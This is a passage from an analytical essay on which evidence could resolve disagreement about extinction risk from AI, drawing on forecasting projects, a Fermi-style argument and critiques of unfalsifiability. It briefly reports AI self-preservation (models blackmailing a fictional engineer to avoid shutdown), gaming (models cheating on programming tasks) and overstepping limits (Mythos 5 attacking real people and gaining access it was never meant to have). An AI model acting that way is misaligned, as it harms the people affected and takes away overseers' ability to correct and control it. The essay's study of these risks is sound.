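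Real tests look even weaker. In a conversation recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said that people who disagreed about a hard takeoff should sit down for a day or so and go over all the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt, the project in which 22 people with opposed views barely converged. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change both sides' estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates.

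The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that sought power in harmful ways. So a result that would persuade one side often wouldn't interest the other.

People can check whether they agree on what a result would mean before it comes in. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, asks forecasters for their probability of near-extinction from AI if some earlier event happens, and again if it doesn't. Their answers imply a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely they think the event is if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who would move from 5% to 20% is using a ratio of 4.75, while someone who would move from 90% to 91% is using a ratio of about 1.1. Both would raise their estimates, but they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

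### Five candidates

A theory of how training gives an AI its goals would be the most valuable criterion. One team could train many models in different ways, and another could use the theory to predict each model's goals before anyone examines the models. Both sides would take repeated success seriously, especially if the theory predicted surprising goals. Its implications for AGI could then be reassuring or alarming. Nobody has such a theory yet, and one that worked on today's models might still fail on an AI powerful enough to resist correction.

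Researchers could also use the same measure to track regard for humans across a series of increasingly capable models. A consistent fall would alarm almost anyone. Stable or rising regard would be harder to interpret, because more capable models are better at recognising a test. The trend also might not last. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a study in which AIs were given badly specified goals. The more capable AIs strayed further from what their designers intended, and the change was sometimes very sudden.

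Researchers could already test for open-ended goals by offering an agent more resources after it has finished a limited task. They could agree beforehand on the task, the offers and how much the agent must give up to accept them. If the agent stopped instead of accepting, that would be weaker evidence than if it accepted, and it would show little about agents that customers had given open-ended work.

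A state AGI programme would be easy to recognise if the government announced it, but a secret one might come to light too late. Either would be a new cause of danger rather than evidence of what AIs want. Boris would roughly triple his small estimate, and Anna might not change hers if she already expected such a programme.

The last candidate is a near miss, in which AI does serious harm or escapes control without killing everyone. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) show how precisely such an event can be defined. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds about whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. One is whether AI systems will disempower many people in some country by 2030. Preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national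 election would count, as would limiting internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months. Another is whether, by 2050, an AI will seek power by such means as hacking or manipulating people, and developers will have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of over $5 million.

Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers. On a scale where 100% is the most anyone could learn about AI extinction, the best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people responding ineffectually, scored 6.3%. The question about disempowerment in one country scored 3.6%, and the one about power-seeking 1.6%. None of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored above 0.3%. Eight people are too few to rank the questions with confidence, but the low scores fit the other project's finding that no single near-term event would settle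 much.

Exact definitions prevent later arguments about whether an event counts, but they can exclude events that matter. For example, Mythos 5's attacks on real people would count as power-seeking under the second question only if stopping the model cost enough. A near miss can also change the danger it reveals, because the next AI may be safer if people respond well. This is presumably why the best question included a poor response.

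| Candidate | Fixed in advance? | Read alike? | Much likelier under one view? | Observable in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how training fixes goals | Yes, through blind predictions | Probably | Yes, if it also holds for AGI | Unknown |
| Regard for humans as capability grows | Yes | If it falls | If it falls | Yes, unless it changes suddenly |
| Limited behaviour when offered more resources | Yes | If the agent keeps paying for more | If the agent keeps paying for more | Yes |
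| State AGI programme | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it is public |
| Near miss | Yes | Mostly | For takeover, less so for extinction | Perhaps |

Bad results on most of these tests could quickly change a sceptic's mind, but few results should do much to reassure someone who is already worried. The main exception is a successful theory of training, which is therefore worth pursuing even though nobody knows whether it will arrive in time.

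### The empty sky

XiXiDu thought we already had one piece of evidence. If life isn't unique to Earth, other civilisations have probably arisen in the part of the universe we can see, and some may have built AGI. An AI that turned everything within reach into paperclips would leave visible traces. Nobody has seen any, so XiXiDu suggested that unfriendly AI might not be the greatest danger ahead.

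But a friendly AI might spread through space too and take its makers with it, and nobody has seen that either. Suppose that *N* civilisations close enough for us to see have built AGI. Let *k* be the chance that such an AGI kills its makers and spreads visibly, and *s* the chance that it spares them and spreads visibly. If the cases are independent, the chance that we see nothing is

(1 − *k* − *s*)ᴺ

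If every AGI spreads, *k* and *s* add up to 1, and we would see something unless *N* were zero. An empty sky would then mean that nobody nearby had built AGI long enough ago for us to see it, and it would not be evidence about how AGIs treat their makers.

We could learn about *k* from an empty sky only if friendly AIs usually stayed at home. With *s* at zero and *N* at ten, the sky would be empty 90% of the time if *k* were 1%, but only 0.1% of the time if *k* were 50%. An empty sky would then be strong evidence against deadly AI. But nobody knows *N*, and there is no obvious reason why only deadly AIs would travel.

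An AI could also kill its makers and never leave its home planet, because its goal was limited or because it destroyed itself in a war with another AI. From Earth, that would look the same as if no AI had existed. If such disasters were common, they would help explain why no civilisation has spread through space.

An expanding AI could also arrive soon after it became visible. If it set out from 100 million light years away and travelled at 99% of the speed of light, it would reach us only about a million years after we could first see it. That period is so short compared with a history of billions of years that almost everyone it eventually reached would have looked before it was visible. XiXiDu's observation therefore counts against visible, expanding AIs being common and close, but it doesn't show what an AGI would do to the people who built it.

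### Whether anything could count against the danger

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any observation. In its account, they treat an AI's bad behavior as evidence of alien drives and its good behavior as possible role-playing. The essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work is plotting to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

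The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats good behaviour as a sign of hidden malice. It is less helpful for estimating the danger, because we know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison one another but have no such experience with superintelligences.

Yudkowsky and Soares do point to evidence, including models that blackmailed people and models that cheated on programming tasks. The essay argues that these are familiar human vices, so the theory that AIs pick up human drives explains them at least as well as theirs does. If that is right, blackmail has a likelihood ratio of about one and doesn't favor either theory.

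Defenders of the danger thesis can reply that it has produced testable predictions. Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable AIs would have reason to protect themselves, and in 2025 several models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Yudkowsky expects training on harder problems to make AIs more persistent, which researchers can check in each new model. These predictions have done fairly well. But someone who expects AIs to copy human behaviour could also have predicted the blackmail, since human writing contains many examples of it.

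The two theories lead to some different predictions. An AI that began hoarding computing power for a purpose no human has ever had would support Yudkowsky and Soares. It would count against them if misbehaviour always resembled human vices and became rarer with each round of corrections, even as models grew more capable. Neither side seems to have agreed to accept the result of such a test.

Another common defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. But that prediction relies on thousands of earlier games, and nobody has watched an AGI take over. Forecasters who can predict an outcome can often also predict part of the path. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where it will be next month.

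*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question on LessWrong, makes a different complaint about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing: they list routes to extinction, and whenever a critic rules one out, another appears. A long list is fine in itself, since ruling out a route lowers the total probability of extinction, from 56% to 42% in the earlier example of three independent routes. But the total may never fall if people can keep adding routes. The remedy is to write down the list before critics respond to it, and to include a probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

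The charge of unfalsifiability also does little to show who is right, because it can apply equally to both sides. If one person thinks AGI will be deadly and another thinks it will be safe, but they expect to see exactly the same things until it arrives, nothing they see before then can support either view.

### Criteria already in use

Hadshar's review shows how people weigh evidence when they haven't settled on a criterion beforehand. In October 2023, Hadshar described the evidence that AIs would seek power against their developers' wishes as "concerning but inconclusive". There was plenty of evidence that AIs exploit badly worded goals, but no public example of one seeking power in this way. Several of the six existential risk researchers Hadshar interviewed said that experiments were only a small part of their reason for concern. One guessed that theory deserved about 60% of the weight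 and examples 40%, but admitted that these numbers were more or less arbitrary.

In 2023, a sceptic could fairly have asked for an example of an AI seeking power. Since then, Mythos 5 has attacked real people and organisations. Some will see this as power-seeking because the AI gained access it was never meant to have, while others will say it was pursuing a narrow task ruthlessly. They would have less room to argue if both sides had defined power-seeking in 2023.

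Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined some criteria in advance. Each has published thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards it intends to apply once a model reaches them. These thresholds are useful because they tie a test result to an action. But a company can revise its own thresholds and often runs the tests itself, so outsiders may not trust a reassuring result. The thresholds also mostly measure what a model can do, which helps in estimating the chance of takeover or misuse, but a model could cross all of them without being indifferent to people.

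Some of the facts that matter have little to do with AI. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. If an AI helps someone design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and biologists can judge better than AI researchers whether it could kill everyone. Benthall thinks AI might only speed up the invention of a virus that people would have invented anyway, so governments should invest in public health whatever they believe about AI.

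This is a good reason to include other sciences in any test of whether everyone would die. But a virus that arrives ten years early could be disastrous if the defences take ten years to build. An AI that had already taken over could also use many other methods, or unintentionally kill people with waste heat, so a finding that no virus could kill everyone would rule out only one possible cause of extinction.

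### Who has to prove what

When nobody has a decisive test, people often argue about who should have to provide one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* puts the burden on Yudkowsky and Soares, on the grounds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps can't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* mocks the idea that nobody may predict a catastrophe until something like it has happened.

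One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's findings thought the burden of proof explained why the two groups argued so differently. Sceptics can point out that no technology has come close to killing everyone. Worried people have to explain why the future will be different, which takes a longer argument. Another reader answered that nobody earns credit for defending a difficult position, and that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

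That warning is sensible, but which side it counts against depends on whose argument is longer. The first point in the worried group's summary of its position was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left this point out of their summary of that group's position. Each side can therefore see the other as relying on a chain of doubtful steps, and no rule about the burden of proof can decide which is right.

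The burden of proof makes more sense when it applies to a particular action. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter said that research into friendly AI would be urgent if the chance of a hard takeoff were above about 2%. That is a low threshold, because the research is cheap and does little harm if the danger is imaginary. Stopping all AI development would do much more harm in that case, so its proponents need much better evidence.

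Building an AGI is also an action. Another commenter observed that, with a world population of 6.5 billion, an AI with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would kill an expected 6.5 million people. Somebody replied that if the same AI had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, refusing to start it would be just as bad. A third pointed out that this doesn't follow if more work could improve the odds first. If a year of safety work cut the 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save an expected 3.25 million lives. Developers who wanted to skip that year would have to show that the delay would cause more expected deaths than the work would prevent.
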